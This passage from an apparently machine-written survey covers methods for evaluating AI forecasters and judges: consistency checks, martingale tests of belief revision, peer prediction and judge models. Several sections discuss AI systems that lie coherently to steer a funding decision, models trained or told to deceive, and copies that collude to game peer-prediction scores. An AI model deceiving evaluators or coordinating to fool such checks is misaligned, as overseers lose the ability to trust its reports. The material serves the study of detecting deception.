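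### Contradictions without an error

A few apparent contradictions are false alarms. Automatic rewording can change a question's meaning. In one of Fluri and colleagues' published examples, the original question asks whether a conflict will cause at least 100 deaths, while the paraphrase asks about "casualties", which can include the wounded. A model may reasonably give the paraphrase a higher probability.

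Forecasts that influence events are a deeper problem. If the foundation closes the programmes the system rates poorly, a high and a low rating of the same programme might each prove correct once acted on. Two copies of the system could then give different answers without either being wrong. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for this.

### The consistent but wrong judge

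The size of a contradiction sets a minimum on the forecasts' error. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that has to change most. In the 60% example, selling half a bet on each outcome guarantees 0.10. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one forecast must be off by at least ten percentage points.

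Checking for contradictions sets no maximum on how wrong a judge can be. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why adding more checks cannot solve this. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a profit against it. A judge that passes the betting test has therefore passed every possible test of coherence on those answers, but the distribution behind them may be arbitrary.

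Incomplete sets of checks are even easier to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It passes seven of the ten checks in total, failing only "but" and the two conditional checks. One conditional check, for example, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails also had the highest correlations with accuracy.

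An AI system can lie and still pass all ten checks. For example, to keep the foundation funding a programme, it could answer every question as if an imaginary trial had succeeded. Its answers would be as coherent as those of an honest system that took the trial to be real. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks can expose lies because they assume the truth is easier to tell consistently. This is plausible for a judge that has to invent each answer separately, but less so for one that can work out all the consequences of a false story.

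A judge that recognizes related questions can also adjust its answers to make them consistent, as the single-prompt experiment showed. The foundation should therefore ask each question in a separate session, with no memory of the others. Even then, a model trained to pass known checks could learn to work out the related questions by itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest training the forecaster against a second AI system that keeps generating new checks the forecaster is likely to fail. This would make contradictions harder to hide, but it would not expose a judge whose false answers are consistent with each other.

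## Testing whether language models revise their beliefs rationally, 2024–2026

The martingale property concerns how a model's answers change over time, whereas consistency checks compare answers given at about the same time. Under this property, a rational judge cannot predict which way it will revise its beliefs. Researchers began testing this on language models in 2024, and their results seem to conflict. Models tended to move further toward their first opinion when they only thought for longer, but they overreacted when they received new data. The difference may be real, but it also depends on how researchers infer a belief from a model's output.

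### Continuing a sequence

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Many researchers had argued that it does this roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested that claim in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It has a model make up results for the other 50, many times over, to help it decide whether to continue. Invented patients carry no information, so on average they should leave the model's predictions unchanged. After *n* real results, the model's prediction for the next patient should equal its prediction for a patient *k* places later:

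P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ)

The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. If the two sides differ, the model's own output has shifted its prediction, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

Their simplest experiment gave models the results of 50 simulated coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. The coins landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Across 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian judge that started with no opinion about the coin. GPT-4 was the main exception, straying for two of the three coins. Across 100 further tosses, models strayed more often.

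Small errors could produce this pattern by accumulating. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of having done so after 25 steps and a 63% chance after 100. But some models also failed over short runs. When the sequence consisted of numbers scattered around an average, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly strayed within 50 steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both strayed when they continued a list that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

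These models are from 2023 or earlier, and few people use language models to generate coin tosses. But the experiments show that training a system to predict text does not guarantee that it will update rationally. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that revises a written probability and a summary of the evidence after each search. The paper cites Falck's results as a reason those revisions may not be properly Bayesian.

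### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues tested reasoning about real questions. For each question *i*, they took the model's starting belief *b*ᵢ and the change Δ*b*ᵢ after it had reasoned. The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

*M* = Σ(Δ*b*ᵢ − average change)(*b*ᵢ − average start) / Σ(*b*ᵢ − average start)²

Suppose the foundation's system assesses five programmes:

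| Programme | Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The average start is 0.5 and the average change is zero. The numerator is 0.015 − 0.001 + 0 + 0.002 + 0.012 = 0.028, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20. *M* is therefore 0.14, so a starting belief 0.10 higher goes with a change 0.014 higher. He and colleagues call a positive slope *belief entrenchment*, because the model moves further toward what it already thought.

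The movement test would give the same result. When the average change is zero, average excess movement equals −2 × *M* × the variance of the starting beliefs. Here that is −2 × 0.14 × 0.04 = −0.011. The value is negative because the system became more certain while its beliefs moved very little.

The slope can miss other predictable revisions. If a system raised every probability by 0.1 after thinking, anyone could predict its revisions, but its slope would be zero. The foundation should therefore also check the average change.

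He and colleagues used three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket;
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it;
- papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which the model had to accept or reject after reading the abstract and the reviews.

The study tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. Some received no special instructions, some were told to question their first opinion, and others were told to argue only for it.

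In step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each slope covers a single step, so the effect can build up over several steps. With a slope of 0.1 at each of five steps, a belief that began 0.10 above the average would end about 0.16 above it. Debate reduced the effect, and none of the 18 slopes for forecasting questions in debate differed significantly from zero.

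The instructions had a less consistent effect. Across all the tests, the average slope was 0.082 for models told to defend their first opinion, 0.072 for those told to question it and 0.075 for those told neither. The three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning all came from models told to defend their opinion when judging papers, though a reliable measure of entrenchment should have given higher slopes under that instruction.

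He and colleagues could compare the score with accuracy on forecasting questions, where setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one above 0.25. Even the best point on that line was barely better than always answering 50%, which earns exactly 0.25.

If a model knows nothing about a set of questions and half the answers are yes, raising its forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 increases its expected loss from 0.26 to 0.29. Becoming more confident therefore made these models' forecasts worse, but it could help a model that knows more, so the result may not generalize to such models. For papers, He and colleagues did not establish a link with accuracy, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Acceptance is also only a proxy for a paper's merit.

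### Whose belief does the score measure?

The beliefs in these experiments came from a *judge model*, a language model used here to interpret another model's reasoning. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each chain of reasoning and had it give a probability for every step. Their prompt asked for GPT-4o's own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how far the reasoning persuades GPT-4o, whose probabilities may differ from those the reasoning model would give if asked.

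He and colleagues defend this approach because users, too, see only the model's output. But a rational reader who knows that a model leaning toward yes will mostly argue for yes should give those arguments little weight. A positive slope may thus come from a judge model that is too easily persuaded.

GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, with an instruction to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. If the conclusion still influenced its earlier estimates, the slope would be too high. Suppose every real starting belief is 0.5 and the final beliefs are 0.7 or 0.3 with equal frequency, so the revisions are unpredictable. If a fifth of the final change leaks into GPT-4o's first estimate, it will record starting beliefs of 0.54 and 0.46. The remaining changes are +0.16 and −0.16, which gives a slope of 4. Real starting beliefs differ from one another, so the effect would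 be smaller, but a small leak could still produce slopes of 0.04 to 0.10.

Other judge models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. For two people who each read about 20 problems, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. The judges therefore broadly agreed on how favorable a passage was, but these figures don't establish that they agreed on the small changes between steps, and they can't reveal an error that all the judge models share.

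### Noise and cautious first answers

Random errors in the readings push the slope the other way. If a starting belief is too high by accident, the next reading will probably be lower, so high beliefs seem to fall and low ones to rise. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that a rational judge's slope will be about

−σ² / (*V* + σ²)

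where *V* is the variance of the real beliefs and σ² is the variance of the errors. If real beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. Noise of this kind would have hidden some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found.

Judge models can also make systematic errors. An error repeated at every step cancels out of the measured change in belief and only pulls the slope toward zero. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) warns of readings that cluster at the extremes or on round numbers. A judge model that records a model's initial doubts correctly but rounds every firm conclusion to 0 or 1 will create a positive slope.

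Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, measured how far seven models moved toward the truth as they received more evidence. The change had a correlation of −0.55 with the starting value. Comparing a change with its own starting value is a long-standing problem in medical statistics, so they also used a remedy from that field, Oldham's method, which compares the change with the average of the first and last values. That correlation was only −0.02, so the apparent relation came largely from comparing the change with its own starting value.

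Oldham's method, which tests whether change is correlated with the average of the starting and final values, is unsuitable for testing the martingale property. A rational judge's change in belief is uncorrelated with her starting belief, but it forms part of her final belief. The change will therefore be positively correlated with the average, making her look entrenched.

As a simpler remedy, the foundation could ask its system for each starting belief twice, in separate sessions, and use one answer as the starting point and the other to calculate the change. Random error in the answer used as the starting point then cannot affect the change, so a rational system's expected slope is zero. Asking the system directly also avoids the judge model, although the system's answer may not reflect the view it would act on.

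Even if a model's beliefs are measured perfectly, a positive slope can result from the model correcting its own underconfidence. Suppose a model can tell which answer is likelier and is right 80% of the time, but first gives a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. After thinking, it says 0.8 or 0.2. Its slope is 2, which looks like extreme entrenchment, yet its final answers are well calibrated and its expected Brier loss has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. This explanation is unlikely for the forecasting questions, where steeper slopes were linked to worse forecasts. It can't be checked in the same way for the r/ChangeMyView opinions, where the slopes were steepest, because they have no outcomes.

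### Agents that receive new data

The study by He and colleagues tested only how models respond to their own reasoning. Akke and colleagues tested how five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to experimental results. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions in a large set, such as the most productive of 1,728 versions of a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model chose three to ten experiments, and the researchers gave it the results from published data.

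Some prompts described the chemistry in full, some replaced the names of the ingredients with labels such as "ligand_1", and others disguised the task as a choice among unrelated things such as cars, trees and animals. This let the researchers vary how much the model already knew while giving it the same kind of data.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They had GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and assign each option, such as each solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in the experiments the model chose. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 across about 13,500 rounds.

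Akke and colleagues then applied both the Martingale Score and the movement test, with a correction for noise in each:

- **Slope.** They used the reading from one round earlier to isolate the real part of the starting belief. With *b*ₜ as the reading in round *t*, the corrected slope is the covariance of the next change with *b*ₜ₋₁, divided by the covariance of *b*ₜ with *b*ₜ₋₁. The error in the earlier reading has no connection with the errors in the change, so it drops out on average.
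- **Movement.** If one reading is 0.1 too high by accident, the belief seems to rise by 0.1 and then fall by 0.1. Successive changes therefore tend to have opposite signs when there is noise. Multiplying them together, averaging the products and multiplying by −2 gives an estimate of the extra movement per round, which the researchers subtracted.

To check the corrections, the researchers simulated a perfectly rational agent and added noise to its beliefs. Before correction, its slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024, so it appeared to overreact. After correction, the figures were 0.002 and −0.001, neither significantly different from zero.

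The real models still overreacted after correction. In every round and in all three versions of the prompt, excess movement was positive and the slope was negative. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The pattern also appeared when the prompt disguised the chemistry, so it didn't depend on prior knowledge of the subject.

The movement correction makes this result more convincing, because it can remove real overreaction as well as noise. If a model truly swings one way and then back, its successive changes also have opposite signs, and the correction subtracts part of that swing. The slope correction is less reliable, because if GPT-5-mini misreads a model in the same way for two rounds and then stops, the error will still look like overreaction.

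"Overreaction" may also be the wrong name for the fault. Augenblick and Rabin showed by example that a judge who partly forgets what she knew before also changes her estimate too much. Akke and colleagues suggest that the first results overwrite most of the model's earlier belief, which seems closer to base-rate neglect than to giving each result too much weight.

The starting beliefs may also partly explain the negative slope. The estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident compared with the real results, and the researchers could not tell whether the models or GPT-5-mini caused the overconfidence. If a model starts out too confident in an option, its belief in that option should fall on average as results come in, so even correct updating can produce a negative slope.

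The beliefs inferred from a model's choices are only a limited check on those GPT-5-mini extracted from the model's reasoning. A model may choose an experiment to gather information about an untried option, even though it predicts a poor result. The reasoning also contained many of the choices, so the two estimates were not fully independent.

A model that overreacts to evidence on average can still underreact to evidence about a particular option. In one chemical task, the best choice was a rarely studied compound, CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose it in 48.5% of its experiments when the task was disguised, but in only 5.6% when it could see the name. It chose X-Phos, a much better known compound, in 12.3% of experiments when the task was disguised and 63.3% when it could see the name. If the foundation's system has absorbed the reputation of a famous laboratory, it might favor that laboratory in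 the same way, even if its average score suggests that it changes its judgments too readily.

Akke and colleagues think their result complements the earlier one, because models become entrenched when they only reason and overreact when they receive data. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and ways of handling noise. Nobody has yet shown both patterns by giving the same model the same questions with and without new data.

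Evidence can still be useful to models that overreact to it. In *Forecast-Dojo*, 12 models that could search dated news made better forecasts as events unfolded. Their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the final third. Without research tools, their forecasts did not improve. The gains came mostly on dates when the models found more new evidence.

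The way researchers select evidence can make revisions predictable. Jenkins and Cardei had a language model write increasingly detailed briefings on 40 resolved questions. When the writing model had access to the outcomes, the average probability that the tested models gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69; when it did not, the average rose only to 0.57. An audit found explicit hints about the outcome in less than 2% of the briefings written with access to the outcomes. That access may have influenced which facts the model chose, although the model may simply have written weaker briefings without it. If the foundation chooses which results to show its system, the person choosing should not know how the programme is doing overall.

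### Training away the drift

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, returned to Falck's question with ordinary multiple-choice tests. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and calculated the exact probability it gave each option rather than using a judge model. The probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then, on average, settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty.

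Two methods reduced the early drift. One was to ask the question separately several times and put those "seed answers" in the prompt. The other was to train the model so that its probabilities for an early answer matched those for answers a few places later. This training used the model's own predictions as its target and did not need the correct answers.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on TinyMMLU, AI2-ARC and CommonsenseQA, in that order. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

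| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61%, 81%, 78% | 0.25, 0.13, 0.11 |
| Repeated answers | 46%, 63%, 50% | 0.18, 0.16, 0.13 |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 61%, 81%, 78% | 0.13, 0.13, 0.20 |
| Training with five seeds | 62%, 81%, 77% | 0.16, 0.08, 0.07 |

Repeated answering without seeds eventually produced stable beliefs, but these were much less accurate than the model's ordinary answers. Seeds restored accuracy, and training improved calibration on all three tests compared with asking once. However, seeds alone made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, even though they reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues conclude that stable beliefs need not be well calibrated and warn that their training stabilizes beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

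This limits what such training could do for the foundation, because even a model that never revised its beliefs would show no drift. Training against drift would also make a good result on the drift test weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model would have learned to produce that result.

### Thinking longer without new evidence

It isn't obvious that the martingale property should apply when a model only thinks. The usual proof assumes a judge who already knows everything that follows from her evidence, so thinking would never change her belief. But people and models do learn by working things out.

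The number 8,633 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 41% of such numbers near that size are prime, so 0.41 is a reasonable first estimate of the probability that 8,633 is prime. Someone might next check whether it is divisible by 7. If it is, as one in seven such numbers are, the probability falls to zero, and otherwise it rises to 0.48. The weighted average of the two outcomes is still 0.41, because (6/7) × 0.48 + (1/7) × 0 = 0.41. Further checks eventually show that 8,633 is 89 × 97.

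The result of a calculation works like new evidence to someone who couldn't predict it. The martingale property can still hold on average over many similar questions if each first answer makes the best use of the thinking done so far. If longer thinking tends to raise answers from 0.8 to 0.84, and the answers it produces are better, the model should say 0.84 from the start.

Inventing patients or repeating an answer is different, because neither provides a new reason to change a belief about the question. Even a judge with limited time to think should therefore hold the same belief on average afterward. This makes the drift that Falck and Kim found harder to excuse than the slopes that He and colleagues found.

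When thinking changes beliefs predictably, either the first answers or the later ones could be at fault. The later answers deserve more trust if the model is cautious, and less if its reasoning merely reinforces its first opinion. The foundation can look for this drift by asking its system for a quick answer and a long one on the same file, with no new results in between. It could then use questions whose answers become known to find out which answers are more accurate, but it would have to assume that the same is true of its research programmes.

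## Scoring AI answers by how well they predict other answers, 2025–2026

A model can revise its beliefs rationally and still lie about them, so the foundation may also want to compare its system's answers with those of other models. Peer prediction does this by scoring an answer on how well it predicts another model's answer.

### Who can predict whom

An American college entrance exam in 1982 asked how many times a circle with a radius of 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with a radius of 3. The correct answer is 4, because going around the circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The people who set the problem got it wrong.

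On a geometry question, somebody who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but those who say 3 won't expect anyone to say 4. In slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Qiu and colleagues turned this into a way for an evaluator who knows no geometry to rank experts. Alice and Bob each answer a question and predict the other's answer. Alice ranks above Bob if she predicts his answer correctly and he fails to predict hers.

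The rule was a teaching example, with no reported experiments. It assumes that Alice and Bob are honest, start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly. But if Alice wants to win, she can answer the question at random and predict Bob's answer as well as she can. Bob then has little chance of predicting her answer, so she will often outrank him even if she knows nothing about circles.

### Adding an expert model

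The method that Qiu and colleagues tested prevents this trick by collecting only answers and leaving the predictions to a third model. It works as follows:

1. Two models, the *source* and the *target*, answer the same question separately.
2. A third model, the *expert*, reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how each tends to respond.
3. The researchers calculate the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer after reading the source's answer. They repeat the calculation with all the source's answers removed.
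4. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

Each model takes a turn as source and as target, and its final score is its average as a source.

Suppose half of all research plans are sound, and two models, the source and the target, each judge 80% of plans correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of plans. An expert that can't judge plans at all initially gives each possible target verdict a probability of 0.5. If it sees that the source called a plan sound, it raises its probability that the target also called it sound to 0.68. The source then scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the target agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. An honest source averages 0.07, while one that reverses all its verdicts averages −0.21.

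The liar loses only if the expert takes its verdicts at face value. An expert that has noticed the reversals can undo them, and the liar's verdicts then predict the target's as well as honest ones would. The score measures how informative an answer is, so a lie that follows a pattern the expert knows scores as well as an honest answer.

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. A second theorem allows different starting beliefs if the groups of participants and experts are large enough. For a yes-or-no question, if the theorem's two measures of how much beliefs vary add up to 1, about 630 participants and 630 experts are enough to keep any gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% confidence. That limit is still higher than the honest source's average score of 0.07. Fewer models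 may be enough in practice, but only experiments can show whether they are.

### Honest and deceptive answers

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, mostly from exams in fields such as mathematics, science and law. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results, not for scoring. They told some copies of a model to give false but convincing answers, then removed any admissions of deception.

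One expert was SmolLM-360M, a model with 0.36 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When the participants were copies of the expert, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 54% of questions. The figure was 80% for participants about eight times the expert's size and 72–79% for two models about twenty times its size. Across all 36 pairings of expert and participant, it ranged from 44% to 81%. The highest figure came from an expert larger than its participants, so using participants much larger than the expert helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high figure.

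In the main comparison, peer prediction got better at separating honest from deceptive participants as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The same small models also acted as judges, rating each answer from 1 to 10. Their ratings were worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

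Qiu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one depends on the informant, so the informant's honesty or dishonesty has a larger effect. If the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.95, the source can add at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, to the score, compared with about 0.69 if the expert starts at 0.5.

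A strong expert can therefore be a poor choice. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the larger expert was at least as big as most of them. Ratings by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. If the foundation has a trustworthy judge stronger than the system under test, it should probably use that judge directly.

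The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged the results by topic, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The worth of a research programme depends partly on values, so the figures for mathematics are a poor guide to how well the method would work for the foundation.

Models told to lie may also differ from models that learned to mislead, so the researchers tested MisleadLM, which had become deceptive when other researchers trained it to earn human approval. The pattern was similar, and weak experts again did well.

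In the training experiment, the researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, using 50,000 false answers, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, and more than it did when a 7-billion-parameter judge chose the preferred answers. This shows that a weak expert can help restore knowledge that a model already had. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest.

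### Total variation as a measure of shared information

If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score equals the *mutual information* between two models' answers, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, recommend a version based on *total variation*:

shared information = ½ × Σ |P(*x*, *y*) − P(*x*) × P(*y*)|

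Here P(*x*, *y*) is how often answers *x* and *y* occur together on the same task, and P(*x*) × P(*y*) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. In the example, both models call the same plan sound 34% of the time, compared with 25% if their verdicts were unrelated. Each of the four combinations of verdicts differs from its expected frequency by 0.09, so the shared information is 0.18.

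Nobody can list all the possible combinations of two long texts. Robertson and Koyejo instead show a critic model pairs of answers, some to the same task and some to different tasks, and ask whether both answers come from the same task. The estimate is

share of same-task pairs recognized + share of different-task pairs recognized − 1

A critic that only checks whether two verdicts match would find a match in 68% of the first kind of pair and 50% of the second, a difference of 0.18 again. Dasgupta and Ghosh used this same difference between agreement rates to pay reviewers. According to *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), total variation is essentially the only measure in its family for which the best possible critic needs only to answer yes or no.

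Both versions of mutual information obey the *data-processing inequality*, so a model that rewrites its answer without learning anything new about the task cannot increase the information that answer shares with others. If a model reverses a random fifth of its verdicts, the 0.18 falls to 0.11. However, the inequality holds only for the true quantity, which an evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of answers.

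Total variation has an advantage in estimation because it can never exceed 1. If two answers share a detail that appears in one task in a million, the logarithmic score for that pair can be as high as ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. A few rare matches can therefore dominate the average logarithmic score, and a sample may contain none of them or too many.

Robertson and Koyejo prove a limit on how much information an evaluator can safely claim to have measured when she knows nothing in advance about how the answers are distributed. An adversary can replace the rarer answers with a finite set so large that repeats are unlikely in the sample. The evaluator can't tell the altered distribution from the original, so she can't safely claim more information than the altered one contains. With 100 pairs of answers, their formula limits a reliable estimate of the logarithmic measure to about 13, even if the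 true value is much higher. Raising that limit by 1 takes about 65% more pairs. For total variation, the limit is 0.999998, almost the maximum. Both limits describe the worst case, so they don't show how either measure will perform against ordinary manipulation.

The researchers tested the measures on translation, summarization and peer review. They instructed some versions of GPT-4o-mini to do each task faithfully and others to distort the content or make little effort. They then checked whether two faithful answers shared more information than a faithful answer and a problematic one. The *area under the curve* is the probability that a random pair of faithful answers scores higher than a random mixed pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Total variation scored 0.70–0.77 on nine of the ten data sets but only 0.54 on peer review, which is the closest to the foundation's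 task.

The researchers also disguised answers to a summarization task by changing the case of letters, adding padding or inserting repeated patterns:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Logarithmic measure | 0.69 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Judge model that saw the original text | 0.66 | 0.54–0.67 |

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared such measures on seven other datasets. They tried to raise scores without adding content, for example by rephrasing an answer or making its claims more extreme. In 30 tests, this never worked against total variation, but it worked 7 times against a logarithmic measure and 18 to 26 times against four judge models. Neither study isolates the effect of the bound, because the logarithmic measures also used a different model or a different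 way of reading the text.

Robertson and Koyejo's measure resisted inflated scores, but when Xu and colleagues made answers worse, it failed to give a clearly lower score in 15 of 37 tests. On two sets of peer reviews, it missed the change when the researchers reversed a review's verdict. The critic only has to decide whether two reviews match, and a reversed review is still obviously about the same paper. A variant that splits the comparison text into separate claims and checks whether the answer supports each one failed only 3 of the 37 tests. Judge models still agreed better with human ratings on most of the data.

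### When the score is an incentive

A score that rewards truthful answers gives a model a reason to be honest only if the model responds to the score. Qiu and colleagues say this happens when a model is trained on the score or reasons about how to maximize it. For any other model, the score is only a measurement, and the proof about equilibria doesn't apply. Most of their experiments used models of this other kind, so they show that the honest answers were more predictive, but not that the score made the models honest.

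Training on the score reinforces answers that predict other models' answers, whether or not the model judges them correct. The most predictive answer is also the one the model judges correct on an exam question that most models can answer, but the two may differ on the rolling-circle question. If a model works out that the answer is 4 while its peers say 3, an ideal expert would learn that an answer of 4 often goes with peers who say 3. But an expert that takes answers at face value will expect the peers to say 4 too, so the model would score higher by answering 3.

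### Shared errors and silent coordination

The example of the research plans assumed that the models make independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their individual error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20%, both models are wrong 4% of the time if ρ is zero and 12% of the time if it is 0.5. In the second case they agree on 84% of plans instead of 68%. The table shows what a source would earn from an expert that knows how often it agrees with the target. In the first three rows, the target is right 80% of the time.

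| Source | Correct | Agrees with target | Logarithmic score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 80% | 68% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Shares many of the target's errors | 80% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Is always right | 100% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Follows the same irrelevant rule as the target | 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Sharing the target's errors more than triples the source's logarithmic score without making the source any more accurate. The source then scores higher than a model that is always right. Total variation gives the same ranking, so using a bounded measure doesn't fix the problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model that sincerely makes the common mistake is being honest, but it means we can't tell from the scores which model is more accurate.

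Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

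Choosing models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, which varied far more from pair to pair than the correlation did.

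They also offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The foundation could ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, but the check misses a shared error when both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

The last row of the table requires models to coordinate, but they don't have to communicate to do so. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models open questions, such as to name a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as a separate copy of themselves. The copies matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern less strongly. Two copies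 trained on a peer-prediction score might therefore settle on an irrelevant rule, such as approving every plan from a famous university, although nobody has shown this happening.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method just rewards the majority. The method still detected deception when participants came from different model families and when honest and deceptive ones were equal in number. But with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover only a model that deceives alone.

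The main remedy Qiu and colleagues propose is a large and varied group, which could include people as well as models. This would make collusion harder. It would also help when a model knows something no one else knows, since the model otherwise gains nothing by revealing it. In their slides, they concede that these remedies are "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Robertson and Koyejo say that their measure shows information shared with peers rather than correctness, and recommend using it alongside expert judgment. They have not tested it on a model that fills its answer with details from the task to increase the overlap with other answers.

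The foundation could also remove university names from the plans before anyone reads them, so that reviewers have fewer irrelevant cues to agree on.

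## AI judges, critics and small sets of verified answers, 2025–2026

Peer prediction uses other models' answers without having any model judge them. Most developers do something simpler and ask a judge model whether an answer is good. The foundation could also have another company's model grade its system's assessments.

Huyen explains in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that judge models became common because they are fast and cheap, can explain their judgments, and need no answer key. By 2023, they did 58% of the evaluations on LangChain, a platform for building AI applications. On one benchmark from that year, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

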